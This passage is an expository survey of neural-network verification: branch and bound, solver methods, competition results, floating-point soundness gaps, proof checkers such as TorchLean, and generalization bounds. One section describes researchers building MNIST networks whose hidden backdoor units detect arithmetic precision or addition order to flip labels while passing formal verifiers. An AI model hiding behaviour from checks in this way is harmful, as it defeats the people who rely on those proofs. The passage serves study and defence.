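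### Splitting into cases

The verifier can recover the lost connection by splitting the region in two. If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, then *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between 0 and 1 and *x*₂ − *x*₁ lies between −1 and 0. The second ReLU therefore outputs 0, and the intervals give *y* ≤ 1. The case *x*₁ ≤ *x*₂ works the same way with the ReLUs swapped. The two cases cover every input, so the specification holds.

Splitting works because a ReLU either passes its input through or returns 0. Once the verifier has fixed which of the two each ReLU does, the whole network is a linear formula, and maximizing a linear formula under linear constraints is routine. Given enough time, a verifier that keeps splitting until it has settled every case is complete.

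The number of cases can become too large to check. A ReLU is *undecided* if its input can be positive or negative within the region, and each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases. An ACAS Xu network has only 300 ReLUs, but if all were undecided there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In practice most combinations are impossible, just as the two ReLUs above are never both positive. In a small region many ReLUs are also decided from the start, so the verifier doesn't have to split on them.

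### What NP-completeness implies

*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved that deciding whether a query about a ReLU network has a counterexample is *NP-complete*. A problem is in NP if anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, which here means running the network on the proposed counterexample. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

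The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose the puzzle is to choose true or false for several variables so that a list of clauses all hold, and one clause is "*p* or not *q* or *r*". Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then

ReLU(*q* − *p* − *r*)

is 1 if the clause is false, which happens only when *q* = 1 and *p* = *r* = 0, and is 0 otherwise. A network with one such unit for each clause can add them up, and the total is 0 exactly when every clause holds. The inputs might be fractions, but a second output can rule this out by adding up *p* − ReLU(2*p* − 1) for every variable *p*. Between 0 and 1, this expression is zero only at the two ends. An input that makes both outputs 0 is a solution to the puzzle, so a verifier that always decided quickly whether such an input exists would also solve every puzzle of this kind quickly.

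This theorem is about the worst case. It means that a complete verifier will probably take impractically long on some networks, and that better engineering won't change this. A given network may still be easy to verify. The contest includes 100 networks built from random puzzles of this type, with up to 100 variables each, and Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved all of them. The theorem also doesn't limit methods that are allowed to return no answer.

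How hard a property is to prove depends on how the network is written as well as on the function it computes. Relusplitter, a tool that supplied some of the contest's queries, rewrites a network into an equivalent one with more undecided units, which makes the same property harder to prove. Conversely, developers can train networks in ways that make them easier to verify.

### Linear relaxation with branch and bound

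Modern verifiers try to avoid splitting by keeping more information than intervals do. Urban works through a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and two output scores, aiming to prove that the first score is always higher. Intervals place the first score between 0 and 10 and the second between −4 and 4, and because these ranges overlap, they don't prove it. But no ReLU in this network receives a negative input, so each score is an exact linear function of the inputs. The first is 3*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ + 2, which is at least 2, and the second is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1, which is at most 1.

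When a ReLU is undecided, no single linear formula is exact, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. This is a *linear relaxation*. If the input *z* lies between *a* and *b*, with *a* negative and *b* positive, then

ReLU(*z*) ≤ *b*(*z* − *a*)/(*b* − *a*).

This line touches the ReLU at both ends of the range and lies above it in between. In the earlier network both ReLUs have inputs between −1 and 1, so each is at most (*z* + 1)/2. Adding the two lines gives

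*y* ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 + (*x*₂ − *x*₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, which proves the specification without any splitting.

A small change to the network makes splitting necessary again. Let

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1).

The largest possible value is still 1. Intervals give 2 and the lines give *x*₁ + ½, which can be as large as 1.5. *Branch and bound* combines the two ideas. The verifier computes a bound from the lines, and if the bound isn't good enough, it splits on an undecided ReLU and tries again in each half:

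1. If *x*₁ ≤ *x*₂, the first ReLU is 0. The line for the second gives *y* ≤ (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2, which is at most 1, so this half needs no more work.
2. If *x*₁ > *x*₂, the first ReLU equals *x*₁ − *x*₂. The line for the second still allows *y* = 1.5, so the verifier splits again.
   - If *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ 1, the second ReLU is 0 and *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1.
   - If *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 1, then *y* = 2*x*₁ − 1, which is also at most 1.

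The proof takes three cases instead of four. In a large network, settling a case early can save an enormous number of further splits.

The best-known verifiers of this kind belong to the CROWN family. A verifier needs lower lines as well as upper ones, because a later layer may multiply a ReLU's output by a negative number. Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU, so α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound. β-CROWN also uses the conditions from earlier splits, such as *x*₁ > *x*₂, when it calculates the bounds. Most of this work is matrix arithmetic, so a graphics processor can handle many cases at once.

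### Solver-based methods

Other verifiers treat the query as a set of constraints and use a general-purpose solver to check whether any input satisfies them all. Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear constraints. It temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output values to be inconsistent and corrects them later.

Suppose the solver is looking for an input to the first network that gives *y* = 2. It could begin by setting both ReLU outputs to 1. Making the first ReLU consistent requires *x*₁ − *x*₂ = 1, but then *x*₂ − *x*₁ = −1, so the second ReLU's output has to be 0 and *y* is only 1. If repairs keep failing, the solver splits on a ReLU. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which applies the method to image networks, reports that in many cases the solver never needs to split.

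NeuralSAT, a newer tool, also records combinations of ReLU states that it has ruled out. If it finds that two ReLUs can't both be positive, for example, it adds this as a constraint and skips every later case in which both are. Solvers and relaxation methods have become more alike, since NeuralSAT also computes bounds and α,β-CROWN calls an optimisation solver for some small networks.

### How far verifiers reach in 2026

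According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), the 2025 contest had 16 main benchmarks. The 2026 contest had 24, with 3,373 queries, and the organisers ran 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 queries (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others. Vibecheck came second, solving 92%. Its developers wrote it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

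These are α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks:

| Task | Parameters | Time limit per query | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
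| Photographs in 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The original attempts to prove properties of ACAS Xu took between seconds and days each, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 queries within the time limit, though they also had much better hardware.

The overall figure of 94% depends heavily on which queries the contest includes. Almost a third of them concern the tiny sentence classifiers, and without those queries the winner's share falls to 91%. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, some with collaborators, and may have known better than others which problems suited its methods. Other choices made the contest harder. For CIFAR-100, the proposers removed every query that a basic version of CROWN could prove. Another benchmark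 consists of queries about robustly trained image classifiers that were chosen to be difficult, and α,β-CROWN solved only 38 of its 60. When that benchmark's proposer ran the tool on all 60,000 queries about the same networks, allowing 1,000 seconds for each, 5% timed out.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 has 138 million, but some of the queries about it let only a single pixel change, and a small region leaves few units undecided. A network with just 275 parameters, taken from a problem in drone control, defeated almost everyone. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 queries about it, while the next-best tool solved nine. (The time limit there averaged only 27 seconds.)

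The tools can also be wrong, which is a more serious worry. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but usually nobody checks a claim that no counterexample exists. The contest organisers can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or they already know the answer. They penalised NeuralSAT for 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN for one. SobolBox, another entrant, reports a property as proved when sampling and optimisation find no violation, a method its developer describes as unsound.

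The best score on vision transformers is doubtful for the same reason. A tool called ACT reported all 200 properties as proved, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's proposers had removed the queries for which they could find counterexamples, so a broken tool that always answered "proved" would probably have got the same score. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues list requiring tools to produce proofs that others can check as a long-term goal, although even a checked proof may ignore rounding errors in the program that runs the network.

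### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, are harder to verify than the image networks above. They use *attention*, which computes a weight for each part of the input and then takes a weighted average. The weights and the values they multiply both depend on the input, and straight lines poorly approximate the product of two changing quantities.

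The vision transformers in the contest are tiny, with two or three layers. They label only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and use a simpler form of normalisation than usual to make verification easier. α,β-CROWN proved robustness at ε = 1/255 for 123 of the 200 images, within 100 seconds each, though the proposers had already filtered out the easiest images.

For language, the contest's sentence classifiers come closest to a safety application. Some of them detect whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot, so that a chatbot can answer honestly. A large model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the network under test classifies those numbers. To build each region, the proposers wrote variations of a sentence, converted them into numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and found counterexamples to the other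 662. The proofs and counterexamples don't transfer easily to actual sentences, because a new paraphrase may fall outside the box and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The proofs also don't cover the large model that produces the numbers.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers models up to the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. It tests whether the model's next word stays the same when the numbers that represent the text change slightly. At 0.002, the largest of three sizes of change, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. But the certificates depend on a safety multiplier, which the researchers raised from 1.5 to 2 after attacks broke two certificates. Their attacks no longer succeeded at 2. This is useful evidence but weaker than a proof, because a stronger attack might break the new certificates too.

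Another approach is to change the model until part of it is simple enough to verify. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces a GPT-2 mechanism that handles quotation marks with a short symbolic program, then adjusts the rest of the model to use it. The resulting circuit has three connections, and a solver verified several of its properties on a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. The paper states that this does not verify the original GPT-2.

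Even if verifiers were fast enough for larger models, they would still need a specification of safety, and nobody knows how to write one. Keeping the next word the same is a precise property, but it isn't what people mean when they ask for a language model to be safe.

### Compact proofs of accuracy

All of these queries treat the network only as a set of arithmetic operations. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding how a network works could make proofs about it shorter. They prove a lower bound on a model's average accuracy over all possible inputs, rather than a property that holds everywhere in a small region.

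"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one layer with one attention head. The paper defines all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs as equally likely. The input distribution is usually uncertain, but here it is known exactly because the task was invented for the study.

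Each proof has two parts. The first is a program *C* that takes a model's parameters and returns a number. The second is a theorem that, for every model *M* of this design,

*C*(*M*) ≤ the accuracy of *M*.

Running *C* on a particular model then gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure the length of the proof by how much arithmetic *C* does. The theorem holds for every model, even one that works differently from what the researchers expected, so a mistaken explanation of a model leads to a loose bound but never a false one.

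The most obvious program runs the model on every input. It gives the exact accuracy, which averages 99.92%, and takes about 2⁴⁷ operations. This is feasible only because the inputs are short. With 20 numbers instead of four, there would be 2¹²⁰ inputs.

To do better, the researchers looked at how the models solve the task. A model pays more attention to larger numbers, almost regardless of their order, and then copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so 52 gets about 12 times as much attention as 50.

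One shorter proof uses part of this explanation. The model's output comes from a weighted average, so if the model is right when each of the smaller numbers fills the remaining places alone, it is also right when they appear together. For the input 10, 50, 20, 30, the proof can check simpler inputs such as 10, 50, 10, 30 and 20, 50, 20, 30 instead. It needs to consider only inputs with at most three different numbers, and it assumes the worst about their order. This takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than checking every input, and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

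Proofs that use the whole explanation are shorter still, at about 2²¹ operations, but the best of the main versions guarantees only 70.2% accuracy, even though the models' actual accuracy is unchanged. Across 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and that a more faithful understanding gave better bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), an essay on judging claims about the inner workings of networks, therefore treats compact proofs as a test for any such explanation.

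The accuracy guarantee drops because the explanation is not perfectly faithful. Attending to the largest number and copying it describes most of what the parameters do, but there are small leftovers that look like noise. Unless a proof includes a detailed analysis of these leftovers, it has to allow for the worst case, in which they add up instead of canceling out. Suppose there are 100 leftovers, each raising or lowering the correct answer's score by 0.1. If their signs are random, the total is typically about 1, but in the worst case it is 10. A model whose correct answer leads by 5 would almost never make a mistake, but this proof couldn't guarantee any of its answers.

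Gross and colleagues call these *compounding structureless errors*. In one of the shortest proofs, bounding the leftovers by a general measure of their size reduced the guaranteed accuracy to 0.0003%, while treating the same leftovers more carefully raised it to about 63%. Such errors can grow quickly as they pass from one component to the next, and the models in this study have only one layer. A compact proof for a model with dozens of layers would need either a far more complete explanation of the parameters or a way to show that the noise cancels.

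## Whether the proof describes the program that runs

Most of the proofs described so far are about functions on real numbers, but computers round their results. A converter may also have translated the network into another file format, and unverified libraries often multiply the matrices, as in Certigrad. Any of these can make the running program differ from the function in the theorem, so the program can violate a property even though the proof is correct.

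### Rounding and the order of addition

Most networks use *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the scale. The common 32-bit format, float32, keeps 24 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, but near 100 million only multiples of 8. The computer normally rounds other numbers to the nearest one the format can represent.

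Suppose one unit of a network adds 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000, and the network answers "stop" if the total is above 0.5. The exact total is 1. In float32, adding from left to right gives

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0,

because 100,000,001 rounds to 100,000,000. Adding the same numbers in a different order gives

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

The network therefore answers "stop" with one order and not with the other. In float64, which keeps 53 binary digits, both orders give 1.

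Programmers rarely choose the order in which numbers are added. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the hardware, the library and how many inputs the program handles at once. It can even vary between runs. *TAO* (2025), a protocol for checking that someone else ran a network correctly, therefore accepts results within a tolerance set for each operation instead of requiring identical bits.

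Rounding can also break properties that hold in exact arithmetic. The SoftSign function, *x*/(1 + |*x*|), never decreases as *x* grows, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that the float32 version sometimes decreases. This matters when a specification requires larger inputs to give larger outputs, as one in the verification contest does.

### Robustness proofs that failed

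Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found images that contradicted the claims of MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They trained one network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, and ran each with five versions of the same operation, convolution, from the machine learning library PyTorch. The attack had three steps:

1. Take a test image that MIPVerify calls robust, and darken it until MIPVerify only just calls it robust. Darkening it by a further ten-millionth would change the verdict.
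2. Use MIPVerify to find the image within ε of this one on which the network comes closest to a mistake.
3. Make tiny random changes to that image, staying within ε, until the real program gives a different label.

The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, which combined 32 images from each dataset with five versions of convolution. The most vulnerable version used the Winograd algorithm, which is faster but has larger rounding errors. The attack succeeded against it on 25 of the 32 CIFAR-10 images.

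Jia and Rinard moved each image to the edge of what MIPVerify would accept, so these figures don't show how often a proof about an ordinary image is wrong. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) does report violations of certificates for unaltered test images. Looser bounds give a verifier some accidental protection. CROWN, for example, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones.

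That protection disappears if the attacker also designs the network. Jia and Rinard built one in which a ReLU's input never rises above zero in exact arithmetic but can after rounding. CROWN verified the network as robust, yet they found counterexamples for all five versions of convolution. The difference in output was tiny, but an extra layer could multiply it by ten million. They therefore reject the fix of proving robustness for ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the margin is large enough.

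Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, explain why a verifier that did its own arithmetic perfectly still wouldn't solve the problem. They call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its proofs are right about the network in exact arithmetic, and *practically sound* if they are right about every output that the deployed network can produce.

Suppose a verifier computes interval bounds for the sum above by adding 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1 in that order. No rounding occurs, so both bounds are exactly 1. This is correct for real numbers, but a program that adds the 1 before subtracting returns 0. If the verifier instead follows the program's order and rounds its bounds outward, the first addition gives a range from 100,000,000 to 100,000,008, and the subtraction gives a range from 0 to 8, which contains both answers. Szász and colleagues prove that interval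 bounds are practically sound if they follow the deployed program's order and precision, but that this is not guaranteed if the order is unknown or varies.

They then used the gap to hide backdoors in an MNIST network. They added units that detect how the machine does arithmetic. The simplest computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 0 in float32 and 1 in float64, and the result controls whether the network changes its labels. One such network labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in float64 and 0.11% in float32. Another network detected the order of addition. With PyTorch on a graphics processor, its accuracy was 0.11% on single images and 98.11% on batches of ten.

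Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on these networks, using 100 images. A practically sound verifier would not have certified any image as robust. All ten configurations missed the backdoor that detects precision, which the researchers set to activate at the precision the verifier wasn't using. Of the three backdoors that detect order, all ten configurations caught the easiest, four caught the next and none caught the hardest. The hardest did not activate in any of the eight environments the researchers tried, so it exposes a flaw in the guarantee but is not yet a practical attack.

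An honestly trained network is very unlikely to contain units like these, and rounding will rarely change its answer when one label scores well above the others. The danger is greatest for a buyer who relies on a proof because they don't trust the seller.

The most direct remedy is to fix the deployed program's order of operations, precision and rounding rules and verify that version, though this rules out many of the methods that make networks fast. Another is to use networks that calculate with integers, because adding integers gives the same total in any order as long as the total isn't too large to store.

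### Exporting the network

Verifiers usually read a network from a file, in a format such as ONNX, that a converter produces from the original program. George and colleagues point out that some converters run the program once and save only the operations it performed. For example, a program might use an ordinary "if" statement to return *x* if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. If the converter runs it on *x* = 3, the file will contain only "return *x*". A verifier could then prove that the network's output always equals its input. That is true of the file, but the original program returns 0 when *x* = −3.

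The file and the program can also differ in how they prepare images or fill in the pixels beyond an image's edge. These differences are easy to miss because both versions run and give plausible answers.

### One graph with several kinds of number

TorchLean attempts to close these gaps by using a single definition of the network for running, training and verification. The definition is a graph in Lean, and the user can choose what kind of number passes through it:

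- Real numbers, for theorems such as the one about backpropagation.
- Intervals and linear bounds, for proving properties of a whole region of inputs.
- Rounded real numbers, for proving limits on rounding error. Each operation gives the exact result and then rounds it.
- IEEE32Exec, a definition of float32 in Lean that specifies every bit. It is slow, but people can both run it and prove things about it.
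- The machine's own floating-point numbers, which are fast but which Lean's kernel can't reason about.

George and colleagues proved that IEEE32Exec's basic arithmetic matches rounded real arithmetic, provided that no number becomes too large to represent and no operation is invalid. They have not proved this for the machine's own arithmetic. They therefore explicitly assume that each operation in graphics processor code matches its Lean definition under stated conditions, including the order of addition. Developers can test this assumption, but Lean doesn't prove it.

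TorchLean treats outside verifiers much as Lean treats tactics. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN can search for a proof in any way it likes, and then it hands over a certificate *C*, which contains the bounds it found at each node. A checker in Lean examines the certificate against the graph *G* and the property Φ. The theorem needed is

if check(*G*, Φ, *C*) = true, then *G* has property Φ.

With such a theorem, a bug in the outside verifier can waste time or cause a rejection, but it can't lead the checker to accept a false claim.

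### What TorchLean's measurements show

George and colleagues tried TorchLean on 30 robustness queries about MNIST networks:

| Where the bounds came from | Method | Proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | Intervals | 0 of 30 | 6.05 seconds |
| Lean | CROWN | 6 of 30 | 22.60 seconds |
| Outside program, ordinary processor | α-CROWN | 13 of 30 | 8.39 seconds |
| Outside program, graphics processor | α-CROWN | 13 of 30 | 7.67 seconds |

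The outside program did equally well on both processors, so its advantage came from optimising the bounds better. TorchLean's developers hadn't finished building that optimisation in Lean. The outside program's 13 results become TorchLean results only after the Lean checker has replayed them. Even the six results from Lean are weaker than theorems checked by the kernel, because Lean calculated those bounds with the machine's ordinary floating-point numbers to save time.

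A second experiment used a linear classifier for 8-by-8-pixel images of handwritten digits. It labelled 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the Lean checker certified 318 as robust for ε = 0.02, in an average of 0.032 milliseconds each. Linear classifiers are the easiest type of model to certify because the gap between two scores is a linear function of the pixels, so the largest possible change in the gap is ε times the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights.

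The third experiment shows how much exact float32 semantics can slow training. It used a neural network that controls a physical system and a second network meant to show that the system is stable. Part of the training consists of searching for states that violate the stability conditions and adjusting the networks to remove the violations. A small run of this stage took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with IEEE32Exec, roughly 80,000 times as long, which is too slow for training a large network. These times are for training the controller, not for using it to choose an action.

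Since those experiments, TorchLean has gained a Lean tactic that reads the code for an operation and proves a limit on its rounding error, according to the project's current description, *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*. Another theorem limits the rounding error of a transformer block, given bounds on its weights and on the exact values at each stage. These limits could make slow, bit-by-bit execution unnecessary for some purposes. For example, if a classifier's leading score is ahead by 0.5 and rounding can change the gap by at most 0.01, rounding cannot change the label.

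Models written outside TorchLean still have an export gap. TorchLean can import a PyTorch model and check the structure and types of the resulting graph, but these checks don't prove that the graph matches the Python program.

### Checking a verifier's answers

Researchers have also built checkers for existing verifiers, most of them for Marabou, a solver-based tool descended from Reluplex. When Marabou concludes that no counterexample exists, it can output a proof as a tree. Each branch is a case, such as "this ReLU's input is positive", and each case ends in a set of linear inequalities that no input satisfies.

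A result called *Farkas's lemma* makes the ends of the branches easy to check. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, it is possible to multiply some of them by positive numbers and add them up to get an obvious contradiction. Take the earlier network ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), with both inputs between 0 and 1. In the case *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, its output is *x*₁ − *x*₂. A counterexample to "the output is never more than 1" would have to satisfy

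*x*₁ ≤ 1,  −*x*₂ ≤ 0,  *x*₂ − *x*₁ < −1.

Adding these three inequalities gives 0 < 0. The certificate for this case is the list of multipliers 1, 1, 1. Finding multipliers can take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that a contradiction in *d* variables never needs more than *d* + 1 inequalities, so three are always enough for two variables.

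The checker also has to be correct. Marabou's first checker was an ordinary C++ program. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a replacement written in Imandra, a system for both programming and proving. The replacement uses exact arithmetic, which makes it somewhat slower. A later version, Imarabou, has a proof that its core uses Farkas's lemma correctly. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes it as the first checker for network verification with a certified core.

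Proof size is a practical obstacle, because a verifier may record many facts that the proof doesn't need. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) trace which facts the final contradiction depends on and delete the rest. Their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but made verification itself 7% to 20% slower.

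These checkers deal with bugs in the verifier, such as those behind the false proofs in the contest. They don't resolve Szász and colleagues' objection, because an exact proof about the network in real arithmetic doesn't cover the deployed network, which uses rounded arithmetic.

### A verified robustness certifier

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, verified the certifying program itself, using Dafny. Their certifier first calculates, for each pair of labels, a limit *L* on how fast the gap between the two scores can change as the input moves. An output is robust if the leading score is ahead of every other score by more than ε*L*. For example, if *L* = 5 and ε = 0.3, a lead of 3 is enough because the gap can shrink by at most 1.5. (Here ε limits the straight-line distance between two images, not the change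 in each pixel.)

Tobler and colleagues found serious bugs in an earlier, unverified certifier of this kind by Leino and colleagues. One appeared when they repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next. This leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged, but the certifier's estimate of *L* became far too small. For an ordinary MNIST network, it reported that 98.42% of test images were both correctly labelled and robust at ε = 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found counterexamples for 8,682 of the 10,000 images. Another bug made the certifier approve any output in which all the scores were equal, even though the slightest change could then decide the label.

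The earlier certifier's method was also flawed, because it estimated how much each layer can stretch a change in its input with an algorithm that approaches the answer from below. Stopping that algorithm early makes *L* too small. The verified certifier uses an algorithm that approaches the answer from above, and it calculates with exact fractions.

On an MNIST network trained to be robust, the verified program certified 95.74% of test outputs at ε = 0.3, almost the same as the unverified program's 95.76%. After calculating *L*, it takes about 8 milliseconds per output. But it works only on simple networks without convolutions or bias terms, and calculating *L* for a CIFAR-10 network took hours. That network was correct and certifiably robust on 35.95% of test images, whereas the best unverified methods, which use more advanced networks, reach 78.1%.

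The proof also assumes some standard facts of linear algebra as axioms. Its theorem applies to scores computed in exact arithmetic, but the network normally computes its scores in floating point. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that some floating-point problems remain.

### What remains in the trusted base

Suppose a company uses TorchLean to certify that a network is robust around a photograph, and then runs the network on a graphics processor. To conclude that the running network is robust, its engineers still have to trust:

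- Lean's logic and kernel, and any axioms that the proof uses.
- The certificate checker. TorchLean's current description distinguishes a report that the checker accepted a certificate from a Lean proof, which also needs a theorem that the checker is sound and evidence of acceptance that the kernel has checked. Without that evidence, the engineers are also trusting the compiler and the arithmetic that ran the checker.
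- The match between the graph and the trained model, including its parameters and the way it prepares images.
- The match between the arithmetic in the theorem and the arithmetic in the machine, including the precision and the order of addition.
- The graphics processor and its software. TorchLean's *CUDA native source map* names the compiler, the runtime system, the hardware, the mathematical libraries and the code that connects them to Lean. The current version also relies on LibTorch, PyTorch's C++ library. Removing a compiler from this list would take a proof about the compiled binary itself.
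- The specification, including the choice of ε and the assumption that every image in the region deserves the same label.

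## Deducing how a model will do on data it has not seen

Almost none of the proofs described so far concern how often a model will be wrong on new data. Gross and colleagues could prove a minimum accuracy for their small transformers only because they had chosen the distribution of inputs themselves. Everyone else has to rely on possibly false assumptions about the data, and deduction gives weaker results when its premises are uncertain.

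### Uncertain premises

Call 1 minus a statement's probability its *uncertainty*. The philosopher Ernest Adams, who developed a logic for premises that are only probable, showed that in any valid argument

uncertainty of the conclusion ≤ sum of the uncertainties of the premises.

If the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one premise is false. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the *union bound*).

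If a hundred premises each have probability 0.999, the conclusion therefore has a probability of at least 1 − 100 × 0.001 = 0.9. If they each have probability 0.99, the lower bound is 1 − 100 × 0.01 = 0, which guarantees nothing. No proof could raise this bound, as a lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner shows. For each ticket, "this ticket will lose" has probability 0.99, but the statement that follows from all hundred, "every ticket will lose", is certainly false.

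If the premises were independent, their probabilities would multiply. Multiplying hardly improves the guarantee in the first case, where 0.999¹⁰⁰ is about 0.905, but raises it from 0 to about 0.37 in the second. The lottery tickets are not independent, because each losing ticket makes the others slightly more likely to win. Independence is an extra premise that needs its own evidence.

Assuming independence is most dangerous when a system relies on backups. Suppose a car has three sensors that each fail 1% of the time, and the car is safe as long as one works. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. But if fog blinds all three at once, they could fail together one time in a hundred.

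Proof assistants such as Lean take a theorem's hypotheses as given, however many there are, so people have to estimate and add up the uncertainties in those hypotheses outside the proof.

### From a sample to a distribution

Statisticians get from a sample to a distribution using inequalities like Hoeffding's. Let *X*₁, …, *X*ₘ be independent quantities between 0 and 1, each with expectation μ. Then the probability that their average differs from μ by ε or more is at most

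2 exp(−2ε²*m*).

To apply this to a model, let *X*ᵢ be 1 if the model gets example *i* wrong and 0 otherwise. The average is then the measured error rate, and μ is the true one. The proof for an average that is too high goes as follows:

1. Pick a positive number λ. The average is at least μ + ε exactly when exp(λ Σ(*X*ᵢ − μ)) is at least exp(λε*m*). A positive quantity with expectation *A* reaches *B* with probability at most *A*/*B*, so the probability is at most the expectation of exp(λ Σ(*X*ᵢ − μ)) divided by exp(λε*m*).
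2. The exponential of a sum is a product, and because the examples are independent, the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations. Each of these is at most exp(λ²/8), because *X*ᵢ lies between 0 and 1.
3. The probability is therefore at most exp(*m*λ²/8 − λε*m*). This is smallest when λ = 4ε, which gives exp(−2ε²*m*).

The same argument works for an average that is too low, which accounts for the factor of 2. The second step requires independence. The proof holds for any kind of model.

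With 10,000 test examples, the measured error rate of a fixed model is within about 0.0195 of its true error rate, with probability at least 0.999 over the draw of the test set. This holds however many parameters the model has. Halving the margin at the same probability takes four times as many examples.

### Paying for the choice

The model has to be fixed before anyone draws the sample. If 1,024 people guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions at random, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them will. Someone who picks the best scorer after seeing the answers will therefore probably pick a person who got a perfect score by luck. Training picks a model in a similar way, by searching for parameters that fit the examples.

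The union bound offers a way to pay for this choice. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights of 16 bits each. There are then at most 2¹⁶'⁰⁰⁰ possible models. If the probability that any particular one looks better than it is by ε or more is at most exp(−2ε²*m*), the probability that at least one of them does is at most

2¹⁶'⁰⁰⁰ exp(−2ε²*m*).

When this is less than 0.001, the guarantee covers every possible model at once, including whichever one the training produces. Solving for ε gives

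ε = √((16,000 ln 2 + ln 1,000)/(2*m*)),

which is about 0.30 for 60,000 training examples. A model that gets 2% of its training examples wrong could, for all this proves, get 32% of new examples wrong.

The bound for the fixed model used one-sixth as many examples but was fifteen times tighter, because it did not have to account for a choice among models. In the formula, requiring 99.9% confidence contributes ln 1,000, or about 7, while choosing among 2¹⁶'⁰⁰⁰ models contributes about 11,090. Choosing among far fewer models widens the margin much less. If a team trains 1,000 models and uses the 10,000 test examples only to pick the best, the margin grows from 0.0195 to about 0.027.

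A theorem of this type is called a *generalization bound*. It limits how far the error on new data can exceed the error on the sample. The actual gap is often far smaller, so neither number is an estimate of how much worse the model will do.

### MLCert

Bagnall and Stewart (2019), in *Certifying the True Error*, proved both kinds of bound in Coq, with a system called MLCert. They applied it to small networks with one hidden layer of ten units, trained in TensorFlow to recognise handwritten digits. There were 240,000 training examples and 40,000 test examples, and the bounds hold with probability 1 − 10⁻⁹:

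| Size of each weight | Accuracy on training data | Guaranteed from training data | Guaranteed from test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 92.5% | 77% | 91% |
| 16 bits | 95.8% | 53% | 94% |

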